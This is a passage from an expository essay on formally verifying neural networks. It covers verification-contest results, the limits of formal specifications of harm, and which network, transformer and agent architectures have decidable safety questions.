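The small vision transformers and VGGNet16 belong to a secondary track. Their results show that parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled every problem for VGGNet16, the largest network, but some of those problems let only one pixel vary. It left 75 problems unsolved for the transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. The team that proposed the transformers had reduced them to two or three layers to make them easier to verify, although it had also removed the easiest problems. The two transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The main track included some larger transformers in a set of image-generating networks with 500,000 to 68 million parameters. The winner settled all 21 problems in that set, but only five inputs vary in each.

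Language models are much larger transformers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGGNet16, the largest network in the contest. None of the contest's problems involved proving anything about a language model. The sentence classifiers come closest, but a language model turns each sentence into numbers, and the tools verify only the small network that takes those numbers as input.

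Some of the verdicts were also wrong. Kaulen and colleagues count errors in two ways, because rounding can make a counterexample work on one machine and narrowly fail on another. If a counterexample must break the property with no tolerance when the organisers replay it, the tools gave 62 verdicts that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. With a tolerance of one millionth, the count rises to 495. Of these, 437 came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and does not claim that its proofs are sound. The winner made no errors under either method.

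One set of 50 problems contained deliberately hidden counterexamples, so every reported proof in it was suspect. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 proofs there, and another tool, CORA, reported 18. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported proofs of 190 of the 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so their results must conflict on at least 19 properties. NNV's entry included a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees for larger networks, which may explain the conflict.

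These figures count verdicts, whether or not the tool supplied a proof. Kaulen and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of having every tool supply a proof when it reports that a property holds.

### The worst case and the typical case

NP-hardness concerns the worst case and doesn't determine how hard it is to verify the networks people actually train. The contest included networks made from 3-SAT instances, with one hidden layer of 2n + m ReLUs, as in the reduction above. Edoardo Manino generated 100 random instances with up to 100 variables, and three tools settled all of them. A hundred variables allow about 10³⁰ assignments, so the tools must have ruled out almost all of them without checking each one. Ordinary 3-SAT solvers also solve random instances of this size easily, which shows that instances of an NP-complete problem can be much easier than the worst case.

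In trained networks, much of the reduction in a verifier's work comes from ReLUs that never switch within the input region, because the verifier does not have to split those into cases. For example, neither ReLU of f switches when x lies between 0 and 1.

The same function can also be easy to verify in one network and hard in another. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen supplied the contest with Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more ReLUs that switch while computing the same outputs. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, the winner settled 78% of the problems. Developers can also make networks easier to verify by training them to have tight bounds, and some of the contest's networks were trained this way. Someone who needs a certificate can therefore choose an easier network, as defenders of certification recommend.

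Some theoretical evidence suggests that hard cases do not depend on an exact arrangement of weights. Wurm describes a result by Soltanalian in which a little random noise is added to every weight of a network before verification. Even then, no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. But a network built to be hard may still be very different from a trained one after its weights are slightly changed. None of these theorems describes typical trained networks, so evidence about them has to come from running verifiers.

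The contest gives that evidence only for a selected group of problems. The competing teams vote on which problems enter the main track, and some proposers remove problems that are too easy. A 95% success rate there does not estimate how often verification would succeed on a network chosen from those in use, let alone on a large transformer, whose attention layers raise separate complexity questions.

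### Properties that have a formal statement

Even an instant verifier would need a property to check. Robustness is one that people can state exactly. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define a network f as robust around a given input x̂ if

```
for all x:   ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε   →   ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ
```

Here ‖…‖ measures distance, and ε and δ are small constants. If the input changes by at most ε, the output must change by at most δ. The network f from earlier has this property around every input when ε = δ = 0.1, because its slope is never more than 1.

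Engineers can also state rules about a particular task. For example, the designers of the aircraft system required that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so the rule can be written as a few ranges of numbers and a condition on the output.

For images, robustness is much further from what people want. A network that gives the same answer to every image is perfectly robust. A useful specification would also cover the images the network will receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set. Specifications therefore use small regions around the training examples, and an image of a pedestrian in unusual light may lie outside all of them. A larger ε would cover more images, but it would also leave more ReLUs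 able to switch, so the proof would require more computation.

The sentence classifiers show the same gap. Their designers wanted, among other things, to protect users from harmful advice by medical chatbots. They generated variations of each sentence, used a language model to turn these into points in a 30-dimensional space, and drew the smallest box around the points. The property to be verified is that the classifier puts every point in the box in the same, correct class. The winning tool found counterexamples in 647 of the 1,080 boxes. But a point in a box need not correspond to any sentence, and a new way of phrasing the same request may fall outside the box, so an exact verdict about the box is only suggestive about the sentences.

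A more detailed specification still depends on someone's judgement. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, replace the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe" with several levels. For example, a robot that mistakes a yield sign for a stop sign makes a milder error than one that mistakes it for a speed limit sign. Their method can prove that a network makes only the milder kind of error. They acknowledge that the analyst decides which errors count as mild.

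### Harm without a complete set of rules

The most ambitious proposals for provable safety aim to prove that a system will not cause harm. One example is a DNA synthesis machine with a guarantee that its products will not hurt anyone. Sceptics argue that this cannot work in the near term, however good the verifier is.

They argue that proving a DNA sequence harmless requires premises about how it behaves in cells and how those cells affect a body. Physics, chemistry and biology do not supply a complete set of these premises in a form that anyone could calculate with. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one very simple cell, with about 2 billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and an infection can do damage over years.

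A simulation would also require data on the state of the body at the start. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A proof also concerns a description of a machine, so somebody would still have to establish that the physical machine matches the description, down to its wiring.

The sceptics cite spacecraft to show what proofs cover. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. They could rule out certain faults in the code, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the onboard computer.

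Some harms also lack a definition. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone attaches a false caption or shows it out of context. Whether a chatbot's answer misinforms depends on who reads it and what they do with it. Even with perfect knowledge of physics, someone would still have to define which outcomes count as misinformation.

A proof can use a rough model instead of an exact simulation, as long as the model allows everything that can really happen and still excludes the bad state. To prove that their simulated car stays on the road, Daggitt and colleagues needed only limits on the change in the wind and on the sensor's error, not a theory of how air moves. For a real car, such limits would have to come from measurement. A gust beyond them would void the guarantee, but engineers are used to working under such conditions.

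Nobody has a rough model of harm to the human body that is both true and useful. A model cautious enough to allow for everything an unfamiliar DNA sequence might do would rule out almost every DNA order. The sceptics therefore have a strong case against a proof of "this will hurt no one", but a weaker one against proofs about machines whose surroundings a few measured quantities describe well. Better AI provers alone would not solve the problem, since a prover needs premises, so AI systems would also have to help with the biology.

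### Narrower targets

Supporters of provable safety reply that this argument attacks a claim they do not need. They propose DNA machines that cannot make certain known pathogens, computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set date. None of these requires a simulated body. For the DNA machine, the property could be:

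```
for every order w and every listed sequence p:
    p occurs in w   →   the machine refuses w
```

This is a statement about strings of letters. A short program can make the comparison, and engineers could prove that program correct with existing methods.

The guarantee is correspondingly narrower. It does not cover a pathogen missing from the list, a slightly altered version of a listed one, or two harmless-looking pieces that a customer joins later. The list can include close variants and shorter fragments, but then the machine will refuse more legitimate orders. The machine must also run only the verified program, which requires physical protection against tampering.

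Such a proof can rule out one route to harm. How much danger it removes depends on how easily an attacker could take another route, which biologists and security experts have to estimate. A developer could apply the same approach to a language model by proving which files or network addresses the surrounding software lets it reach. That proof would not show whether the text the model sends to a permitted address does damage.

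### What evidence would count against this view

The cost objection would weaken if verifiers were catching up with the networks people deploy. Results on the aircraft networks are encouraging. When Katz and colleagues introduced these networks, verification took from seconds to days and never finished on some problems. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. Search methods are also still improving. Davis (2026) reports consistent speedups in Marabou and α,β-CROWN from checking the effects of possible splits before choosing one.

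But these networks have only 300 neurons, and faster proofs for a fixed network do not show how computing time grows with network size. Measuring that growth would require a family of networks of increasing size, tested every year with the same properties and computing budget. The contest does not yet provide this measurement because its problems and time limits change. Kaulen and colleagues suggest adding problems designed for comparison between years. The seventh round of VNN-COMP was scheduled for July 2026.

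If the largest network that tools could verify grew tenfold every year from the 138 million parameters of VGGNet16, it would reach the size of GPT-3 in a little over three years, compared with more than ten years if it only doubled annually. Both estimates are optimistic, because VGGNet16 is not a transformer and some of its verification problems let only one pixel vary. They also assume that the properties stay fixed, so verifying a larger network by shrinking the input regions would not count as progress.

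A formal definition of harm that experts in some field accept as adequate would be strong evidence against the claim that harm has no formal definition. The experts could test a proposed definition on cases its writers had not seen, including past accidents and ordinary uses that hurt nobody. If it reliably separated harmful cases from harmless ones, and kept doing so as people found new ways to misuse the system, the claim would be false for that field. Medical advice would be a hard test because the same sentence can help one patient and injure another.

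## Which kinds of neural network have decidable safety questions

Trained networks are a narrower class than the set of all programs, which is the class pessimists assume must be verified. The undecidability theorems apply to networks only if safety questions about them can encode the runs of an arbitrary machine. That depends on which functions the nodes compute, how long the inputs may be, and how many digits the numbers may have.

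### Feed-forward ReLU networks

A feed-forward network is a loop-free program, so its safety reduces to a first-order formula, as it did for N. A ReLU node with incoming sum b and output u contributes

```
(b ≥ 0 and u = b)  or  (b < 0 and u = 0)
```

and the formula for the whole network joins these pieces with "and". As Wurm observed, such a formula needs only addition, comparison and multiplication by constants. Logicians call this language linear real arithmetic.

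An algorithm can decide any statement of linear real arithmetic by eliminating its variables one at a time. For example, in the branch of f where only the first ReLU is on, f(x) > 1 requires x ≥ 0, x > 1 and x < 1. Some real x satisfies these constraints exactly when every lower limit is below every upper limit, which here means 0 < 1 and 1 < 1. These comparisons no longer contain x, and the second is false, so no such x exists. When there are more variables, the limits are expressions in the other variables, and repeating the step removes those too. The method also handles "for all x, P is true", which means the same as "there is no x for which P is false".

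Verification is decidable even when the inputs range over all real numbers. The usual proofs of undecidability need a counter that can grow without limit, which linear real arithmetic can't express because its formulas can't define the set of whole numbers.

The absence of loops isn't enough by itself. Consider feed-forward networks whose nodes can also multiply two values and take sines. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation p(x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 with integer coefficients has an integer solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that none exists. Give the network the inputs x₁, …, xₖ and c, and call the result bad if

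```
3 ≤ c ≤ 4   and   sin(c) = 0   and   p(x₁, …, xₖ) = 0
and   sin(c·x₁) = 0,  …,  sin(c·xₖ) = 0
```

The first two conditions force c to equal π, and the last line then forces each x to be an integer. A bad result is therefore possible exactly when the equation has an integer solution, so no algorithm can verify all such networks over unbounded inputs. Tarski's algorithm can decide the question for networks that use multiplication but not sines.

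### Sigmoid, tanh and Tarski's question

Many networks replace ReLU with smooth functions such as the sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. Both involve the exponential function, which Tarski's algorithm doesn't cover. In the 1950s, Tarski asked whether an algorithm could still decide every first-order statement about the reals if the language included eˣ, and nobody knows the answer. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

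Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connect Tarski's exponential function problem to neural networks by two reductions. The first rewrites y = σ(x) as (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ and expresses tanh with a similar equation. An algorithm that decides the first-order theory of the real numbers with exponentiation would therefore also verify every sigmoid and tanh network.

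The second reduction goes from the exponential function back to networks. It needs an additional and much less common node function, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). For x between 0 and 1,

```
ln(x)  =  σ⁻¹(x)  −  2·tanh⁻¹(x)  +  NLReLU(x)
```

where σ⁻¹(x) is the number a with σ(a) = x. A verification question can express this by asking for an a that satisfies the equation. For x ≥ 1, ln(x) is just NLReLU(x − 1). Logarithms then give multiplication of positive numbers, since ln(ab) = ln(a) + ln(b), and the two together express the function that takes x to e raised to the power 1/(1 + x²). Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that deciding all statements about this restricted exponential is enough to answer Tarski's question positively.

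Verification is therefore decidable for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU exactly when Tarski's question has a positive answer. For ordinary sigmoid and tanh networks, only the first reduction applies, so a negative answer would not show that verification is undecidable. Isac and colleagues leave open whether their second reduction works without NLReLU. They also cite a proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

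Whether the exact problem is decidable matters little in practice when the inputs have fixed limits. Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds c. A program can keep dividing the input region into smaller boxes, bounding the output on each box and testing a point inside it. If the maximum output is below c, the bounds eventually become tight enough to prove the property. If it is above c, the output at some tested point eventually exceeds c. The search runs forever only when the maximum is exactly c, and an engineer can avoid that by accepting a small error. With that tolerance, the problem is decidable and NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks.

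### A counter inside a recurrent network

A recurrent network carries some numbers over from one round to the next. In 1995, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag published a proof that recurrent networks with fixed weights can simulate any Turing machine, provided that they calculate exactly. A counter illustrates the idea. Store the whole number n as q = 2⁻ⁿ, so that 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Then:

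- to add one to n, replace q with q/2;
- to subtract one from n, replace q with 2q;
- to test whether n is 0, compute ReLU(2q − 1), which is 1 if n = 0 and 0 otherwise.

The network also has to choose between these operations. Let i, d and k be signals for "increment", "decrement" and "keep", of which exactly one is 1 and the others are 0, with d = 1 allowed only if n is at least 1. The new value of q is then

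```
ReLU(q/2 + i − 1)  +  ReLU(2q + 2d − 2)  +  ReLU(q + k − 1)
```

because each term whose signal is 0 vanishes. The following run adds a = 2 to b = 1 by moving one unit at a time from a to b until a is 0.

| Round | a | Stored for a | b | Stored for b | Zero test on a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1 |

Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that a machine with two counters and a finite list of instructions can simulate any program. A recurrent network can simulate such a machine by storing the two counters and one additional number per instruction, equal to 1 for the current instruction and 0 for the others. The network ignores the content of its input, carries out one instruction for each item in the sequence, and outputs 1 once the machine has halted. The property "no input sequence produces the output 1" then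 holds exactly when the machine runs forever, so no algorithm can decide it for all recurrent networks.

Every run of the network still ends when its input does. The difficulty comes from proving a claim about sequences of every length, as it did for the always-halting program g.

The counter also requires unlimited precision. Written in binary, 2⁻ⁿ has n digits after the point, so each increment needs one more bit. Floating-point formats allow more increments because they store the exponent separately, but the exponent's range is also limited. In the common 64-bit format, the smallest positive number is 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴, so the 1,075th increment gives 0, and doubling 0 cannot recover the count.

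A recurrent network with fixed precision has only finitely many states. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) notes that a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states can represent a network that carries D numbers of k bits each from one step to the next. An algorithm can find every state that an input sequence can reach and check whether any of them is bad, so safety is decidable for sequences of every length. Two 16-bit numbers give about 4.3 billion states, which a computer can search, but a thousand such numbers give 2^16,000 states, which is too many to search exhaustively.

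The simulation also depends on exact weights, which training would be unlikely to produce. If the two factors were 0.501 and 1.99 instead of 0.5 and 2, an increment followed by a decrement would multiply q by about 0.997. After 230 such pairs starting from a counter of 0, q would have fallen from 1 to below 1/2, and the zero test would fail. Verification could still be undecidable for networks with imprecise weights, since another construction might correct its own errors.

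### State-space models

State-space models are an alternative to transformers for processing text and other sequences. Each layer updates its stored numbers h by a linear rule, h′ = A·h + B, where B depends on the current item, as does A in some models. A feed-forward network then computes the layer's output. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) prove that no algorithm can decide, for all state-space models, whether some input makes the model output 1, which amounts to deciding whether a safety property fails. The problem is undecidable even when A is the same at every step.

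In the proof, the input sequence lists a supposed run of a two-counter machine, and the model only has to check the run, not carry it out. One layer adds up the increments and decrements, and later layers test each claim against the totals. For example, the sequence "increment, increment, decrement, counter is zero" fails because the total is 1 when the last claim appears. The model accepts an input exactly when it is a genuine halting run, so it accepts some input exactly when the machine halts.

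Checking needs much less precision than the halving counter. After t steps, a total is at most t, so storing it takes about log₂ t bits, or 20 bits for a million steps. Alsmann and Lange therefore find that the problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It becomes decidable if either the number of bits or the input's length has a fixed limit. For models in which A can depend on the current item, the problem with a constant number of bits is PSPACE-complete.

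### One pass through a transformer

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its attention layers combine information from different positions. Each position computes a score for every position it can attend to, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the values stored there. Softmax, the usual way to compute the weights, gives every position some weight. A simplified rule called hardmax divides all the weight equally among the positions with the highest score.

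*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide, for all transformers that take a whole sequence and produce a single verdict, whether some sequence gets the verdict "accept". The proof uses a tiling puzzle, which has a finite set of tile types and rules about which tiles may lie next to or below each other. An input lists the tiles of a triangle row by row. We can think of each row as a snapshot of a machine's memory, with the vertical rules allowing only legal steps from one row to the next. To check a tile in row i (counting from 0), one attention head finds the next tile in the sequence, and another finds the tile i + 1 places further on, which lies directly below. The transformer accepts exactly the correctly tiled triangles that begin and end with specified tiles.

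That proof used hardmax and detailed information about each token's position, so it was unclear whether the result held for softmax. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) extended it to softmax transformers with two attention layers and no information about position. These transformers can only count tokens, but that is enough to encode Hilbert's tenth problem.

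Two transformer layers can multiply the shares of two tokens in a text. When all scores are equal, attention takes a plain average, so the first layer can give every position the share B of tokens that are "b". A ReLU step keeps B at the positions that hold "a" and puts 0 everywhere else. Averaging again gives A·B, where A is the share of tokens that are "a". Products of two counts are enough, because extra unknowns can break up higher powers. For example, x³ = y becomes z = x² and xz = y. A transformer can then accept exactly the texts whose token counts solve a given system of equations. For x² + y² = z², one such text has 3 a's, 4 b's and 5 c's.

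Both undecidability results hold when precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but neither holds when the number of bits is fixed. The 2024 paper proves that if a transformer with fixed-width numbers and periodic position information accepts any text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the transformer's size. With so few distinct values available, some part of any longer text can be removed without changing whether the transformer accepts it. An algorithm can therefore decide whether the transformer accepts at least one text by trying every text up to that length.

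Even when a safety question is decidable, the procedure that decides it may take an extremely long time to stop. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin study transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other, for example the nearest matching token to its left. Even with fixed-precision integers, deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, so some instances provably require exponential memory. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose size grows polynomially with n but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens. At n = 6, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ tokens, so testing on texts of ordinary length could not find one that the network accepts.

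Limiting the length of the text makes the question decidable in any number format that a computer can evaluate. The question is then NP-complete if the permitted length is comparable to the size of the transformer's description. If the description can be much shorter than the permitted length, because a few digits can specify a limit of billions, the question is NEXPTIME-complete and provably has no fast algorithm, even if P equals NP.

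### Graph networks

A graph network takes a graph as its input, such as a molecule's atoms joined by bonds. Each node combines its numbers with those of its neighbours over a fixed number of rounds. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proved that verification is undecidable for graph networks that classify whole graphs of any size.

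If the network classifies single nodes instead, limiting the number of neighbours each node can have restores decidability. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) notes this for robustness. After two rounds, a node's result depends only on nodes at most two steps away. If no node has more than three neighbours, the result depends on at most ten nodes, including the node itself. There are finitely many ways to connect ten nodes, and for each we can unroll the rounds into an ordinary feed-forward network. According to *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026), earlier researchers used this kind of unrolling to verify job schedulers.

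### Generating text step by step

A chatbot runs its transformer once for each token it generates, then adds that token to the input for the next run. This loop can repeat any number of times, so what the chatbot can compute depends on how much of the earlier text it can keep. Cui, Wei and He (2026) object in *Position* that many proofs of Turing-completeness for transformers let the precision or the context window grow with the input. They argue that such proofs describe a family of larger and larger models, whereas a developer deploys one model with fixed precision and a fixed window.

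A proof by Jiang and colleagues uses the same softmax transformer for all inputs. But Brosamle and Eckstein (2026) point out in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that the proof requires numerical precision proportional to the simulated machine's running time.

Cui and colleagues show that, for a fixed model, whether safety is decidable depends on the software that manages the context. If the software replaces old text with a summary of limited length, the system has constant memory. This makes it a finite automaton, so its safety is decidable for prompts of every length.

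Suppose instead that the software keeps the text in a queue. The transformer reads the tokens at the front, and the software adds the new token at the back and removes the first one. The queue therefore stays the same length as the prompt, and the system's memory is proportional to that length. Safety is decidable for any single prompt, because the queue has finitely many possible contents and the run must eventually stop or repeat itself. Safety across prompts of every length is undecidable, because a prompt can list a supposed halting run of some machine, and memory proportional to the prompt's length is enough to check it.

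The queue system and the state-space model that checks runs are not Turing-complete, so showing that a network is not Turing-complete is not enough to show that its safety is decidable over all inputs. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a single transformer with fixed precision is not Turing-complete, even if it writes out its reasoning first. It cannot correctly evaluate 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on for sums of every length, because rounding eventually prevents it from telling long inputs apart. Proving that its safety is decidable requires a separate argument, such as the limit on the length of the shortest accepted text.

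Qiao and colleagues also prove that adding external memory changes the result. Their agent is a loop in which one transformer selects the next action, another performs it, and simple tools read from and write to an unlimited memory. Each cycle carries out one step of a Turing machine. The precision the transformers need depends on how many internal states the machine has but not on the input, so a fixed agent can simulate a universal machine, and therefore no algorithm can decide the safety of every system in this class.

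They tried the same design with trained models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions containing 1 to 30 operations. GLM4.5-air solved 73% of them in a single response and 83% as an agent. External memory helped, but an agent that fails on 17% of such short calculations does not reliably simulate a Turing machine. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Defending decidability on the basis of this gap would require defining the class of weights that training does find and proving that verification is decidable for that class, which nobody has done.

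### What finiteness buys

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of a million tokens has 100,000^1,000,000, or 10^5,000,000, possible prompts that fill the window. Because this number is finite, exhaustive search decides safety in principle, but a computer that tried a billion billion prompts per second for the present age of the universe would test only about 4 × 10³⁵ of them.

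The small network f has infinitely many inputs, but three cases cover them all. A proof can be short when some structure lets one argument cover many inputs, and knowing that the number of inputs is finite doesn't reveal such structure. Defenders of certification are right that fixed precision and a fixed window take a deployed network out of the undecidable class, but they still have to find that structure for a short proof.

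### A deployed model with tools and memory

A deployed assistant usually combines a network with software that chooses what goes into the context window, and it may be able to store files and run code. Cui and colleagues note that if this software can call a tool that executes arbitrary programs, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever transformer it contains. The undecidability then comes from the code interpreter, so retraining the network can't remove it.

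The assistant's disks are finite, so its safety is decidable. The same is true of any laptop, yet nobody verifies a laptop's software by checking every possible state of its memory. Whether to model the assistant's memory as finite or unlimited depends on the claim being certified. "The assistant never does X within 24 hours and 10 gigabytes of storage" concerns a finite system. "The assistant never does X, however long it runs and however much storage we add" needs a model with unlimited memory, and no algorithm can decide every claim of that kind.

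One can tell which claim is appropriate by reading the software around the network, without examining the weights. The code shows whether old text is summarised, queued or saved without limit, whether the tools accept arbitrary programs, and whether anything enforces the quotas on time and storage. If the operator enforces no quotas or expects to raise them, a certificate for the finite system will eventually stop applying.

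A particular property may be easy to prove even if the system has unlimited memory. For example, engineers don't need to examine what the assistant computes to prove that it can reach only certain network addresses.

The table gives the status of each class of systems. "Growing" precision means the number of bits increases with the logarithm of the input length.

| Architecture | Number format | Bound on inputs or memory | Status |
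|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, ReLU | Exact reals | None | Decidable |
| Feed-forward, multiplication and sine | Exact reals | None | Undecidable |
| Feed-forward, sigmoid or tanh | Exact reals | None | Open; decidable with one hidden layer |
| Recurrent, ReLU | Exact | Any length | Undecidable |
| Recurrent | Fixed precision | Any length | Decidable |
| State-space model | Exact or growing | Any length | Undecidable |
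| State-space model | Fixed precision | Any length | Decidable |
| Transformer, one pass | Exact or growing | Any length | Undecidable |
| Transformer, one pass | Fixed precision | Any length | Decidable |
| Transformer, one pass | Any computable format | Fixed maximum length | Decidable |
| Graph network, classifying whole graphs | Exact | Any size | Undecidable |
| Graph network, classifying single nodes | Exact | Limited number of neighbours | Decidable |
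| Text generator with summarised context | Fixed precision | Any prompt length | Decidable |
| Text generator with a queue | Fixed precision | One given prompt | Decidable |
| Text generator with a queue | Fixed precision | Any prompt length | Undecidable |
| Agent with external memory | Fixed precision | Unlimited memory | Undecidable |
| Agent with external memory | Fixed precision | Fixed limits on input and memory | Decidable |

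## Whether neural networks are non-regular programs

Bounds on memory and precision are one way to separate decidable from undecidable safety questions. Dynamic logic has another, which is whether the programs are regular. Its propositional version is decidable for regular programs, but adding certain non-regular ones makes validity Π¹₁-complete, above the whole arithmetical hierarchy. Neural networks do not look regular, so reasoning about them might seem hopeless.

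This argument conflates three meanings of "non-regular". In dynamic logic, the word describes a program's control flow, the order in which its steps may occur. In formal language theory, it describes the set of inputs a system accepts. Informally, it describes trained weights in which nobody can see a pattern. The Π¹₁ result is about control flow, and most networks are regular in that sense.

### Programs that need a stack

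In propositional dynamic logic, letters with no fixed meaning stand for basic steps (a, b) and basic conditions (p), and a formula is valid if it is true whatever the letters stand for. Validity is decidable because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a formula that is true anywhere is true in some system whose number of states is at most exponential in the formula's length. An algorithm can therefore look for a counterexample in every system up to that size. Pratt found a faster method that takes exponential time, which Fischer and Ladner had already shown to be necessary in the worst case.

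Harel and colleagues introduce non-regular programs with the instruction "while p do a; now do b the same number of times". If a is "buy a loaf of bread" and b is "pay $1", the regular program (a ; b)* pays for each loaf at once, while the new program pays for them all at the end of the month. A finite automaton cannot describe this control flow because the number of unpaid loaves has no limit. A recursive procedure can:

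```
V  =  if p then (a ; V ; b) else do nothing
```

A pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack, can also match each a with a b. It puts a marker on the stack at every a and takes one off at every b. A program is called context-free if a pushdown automaton can describe its control flow.

Adding all context-free programs to propositional dynamic logic makes validity Π¹₁-complete. Adding just aⁿbaⁿ, which does a some number of times, then b once, then a the same number of times again, has the same effect. But the logic remains decidable if the only addition is aⁿbⁿ, which does a some number of times and then b the same number of times.

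This is because aⁿbaⁿ makes it possible to write a formula that is true only in a system containing a run of a given machine. A row of a-steps represents a snapshot of the machine's memory, with one memory cell at each state along the row, and a b-step leads to the next row. The formula has to compare each cell with the same cell in the next snapshot. From a cell with n a-steps left in its row, aⁿbaⁿ leads exactly n a-steps into the next row, which is the same cell if every second row lists the memory backwards. The formula can therefore require every cell to change according to the machine's rules, however many rows the run takes.

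With aⁿbⁿ, the rows have to alternate between a-steps and b-steps. The program connects a row of a's to the row of b's after it, but connecting that row of b's to the next row of a's would require bⁿaⁿ. Adding both programs makes validity Π¹₁-complete again.

The two programs also differ in how the automaton uses its stack. For aⁿbⁿ, it always adds a marker at an a and removes one at a b. For aⁿbaⁿ, it must add a marker at each a before the b and remove one at each a after it, so the letter alone does not determine the action. *Propositional Dynamic Logic with Recursive Programs* (Löding, Lutz and Serre, 2006) generalizes this by sorting the letters in advance into those that add to the stack, remove from it or leave it alone. The logic stays decidable with all the programs that pushdown automata can recognize under this restriction. All such automata have stacks of the same height after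 reading the same letters, so a decision procedure can track several of them with one stack.

| Programs added to the regular ones | Deciding validity |
|---|---|
| None | EXPTIME-complete |
| aⁿbⁿ | 2-EXPTIME-complete |
| All programs whose letters fix the stack action | 2-EXPTIME-complete |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Decidable |
| aⁿbaⁿ | Π¹₁-complete |
| aⁿbⁿ and bⁿaⁿ | Π¹₁-complete |
| All context-free programs | Π¹₁-complete |
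| a repeated 2ⁿ times | Undecidable |

2-EXPTIME allows running times with an exponential in the exponent. Adding a program that is further from regular does not always make the logic undecidable. The logic remains decidable with aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is not even context-free. Harel and colleagues leave open whether it is decidable with a repeated n² times. They conjecture that it is undecidable with a repeated n³ times, where a decision procedure would settle several classical open problems in number theory.

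The decidable cases can also become undecidable when the logic is extended. Bednarczyk (2023) proves in *Exploring Non-Regular Extensions of Propositional Dynamic Logic with Description-Logics Features* that aⁿbⁿ makes the logic undecidable once formulas can name individual states. Some questions are undecidable even when all programs are regular. Harel and colleagues report that deciding whether a formula follows from all instances of a given pattern is Π¹₁-complete.

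### The control flow of networks

The network program N uses only sequence and choice, as does any feed-forward ReLU network. If each ReLU is a choice between two cases, a network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ computation sequences. This set is regular because every finite set of sequences is regular.

A recurrent network is a while loop that runs once per input item, and a text generator is one that runs once per token. Attention needs nested loops because each position computes a score for many others, but nested loops are still regular. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), a network that steers a machine appears as (controller ; plant)*, where "plant" stands for the machine and its surroundings. This has the same form as the loop B*.

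The software around a network can be non-regular. Suppose an agent splits hard tasks in two and calls itself on each part:

```
handle(task)  =  if simple(task) then answer
                 else split ; handle(part 1) ; handle(part 2) ; combine
```

Every "split" needs a "combine" later, and without a limit on nesting, the agent needs a stack to keep track of them. A maximum depth of, say, five levels would make the control flow regular. Even without a limit, this agent falls in the class that Löding and colleagues proved decidable, because "split" always adds to the stack and "combine" always removes from it.

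A programmer can also make control flow regular by moving the stack into the data. For the bread program, a counter is enough:

```
n := 0 ; while p do (a ; n := n + 1) ; while n > 0 do (b ; n := n − 1)
```

The text of this program allows a computation sequence with three a's and five b's, but the tests on n block it. Similarly, the agent could keep a to-do list and work through it in a single loop. Harel and colleagues note that any recursive program over the whole numbers can be expressed as a while program. Whether a system is regular therefore depends partly on how someone chose to write it, so regularity is a poor guide to whether the system is safe.

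### Why the Π¹₁ result does not carry over

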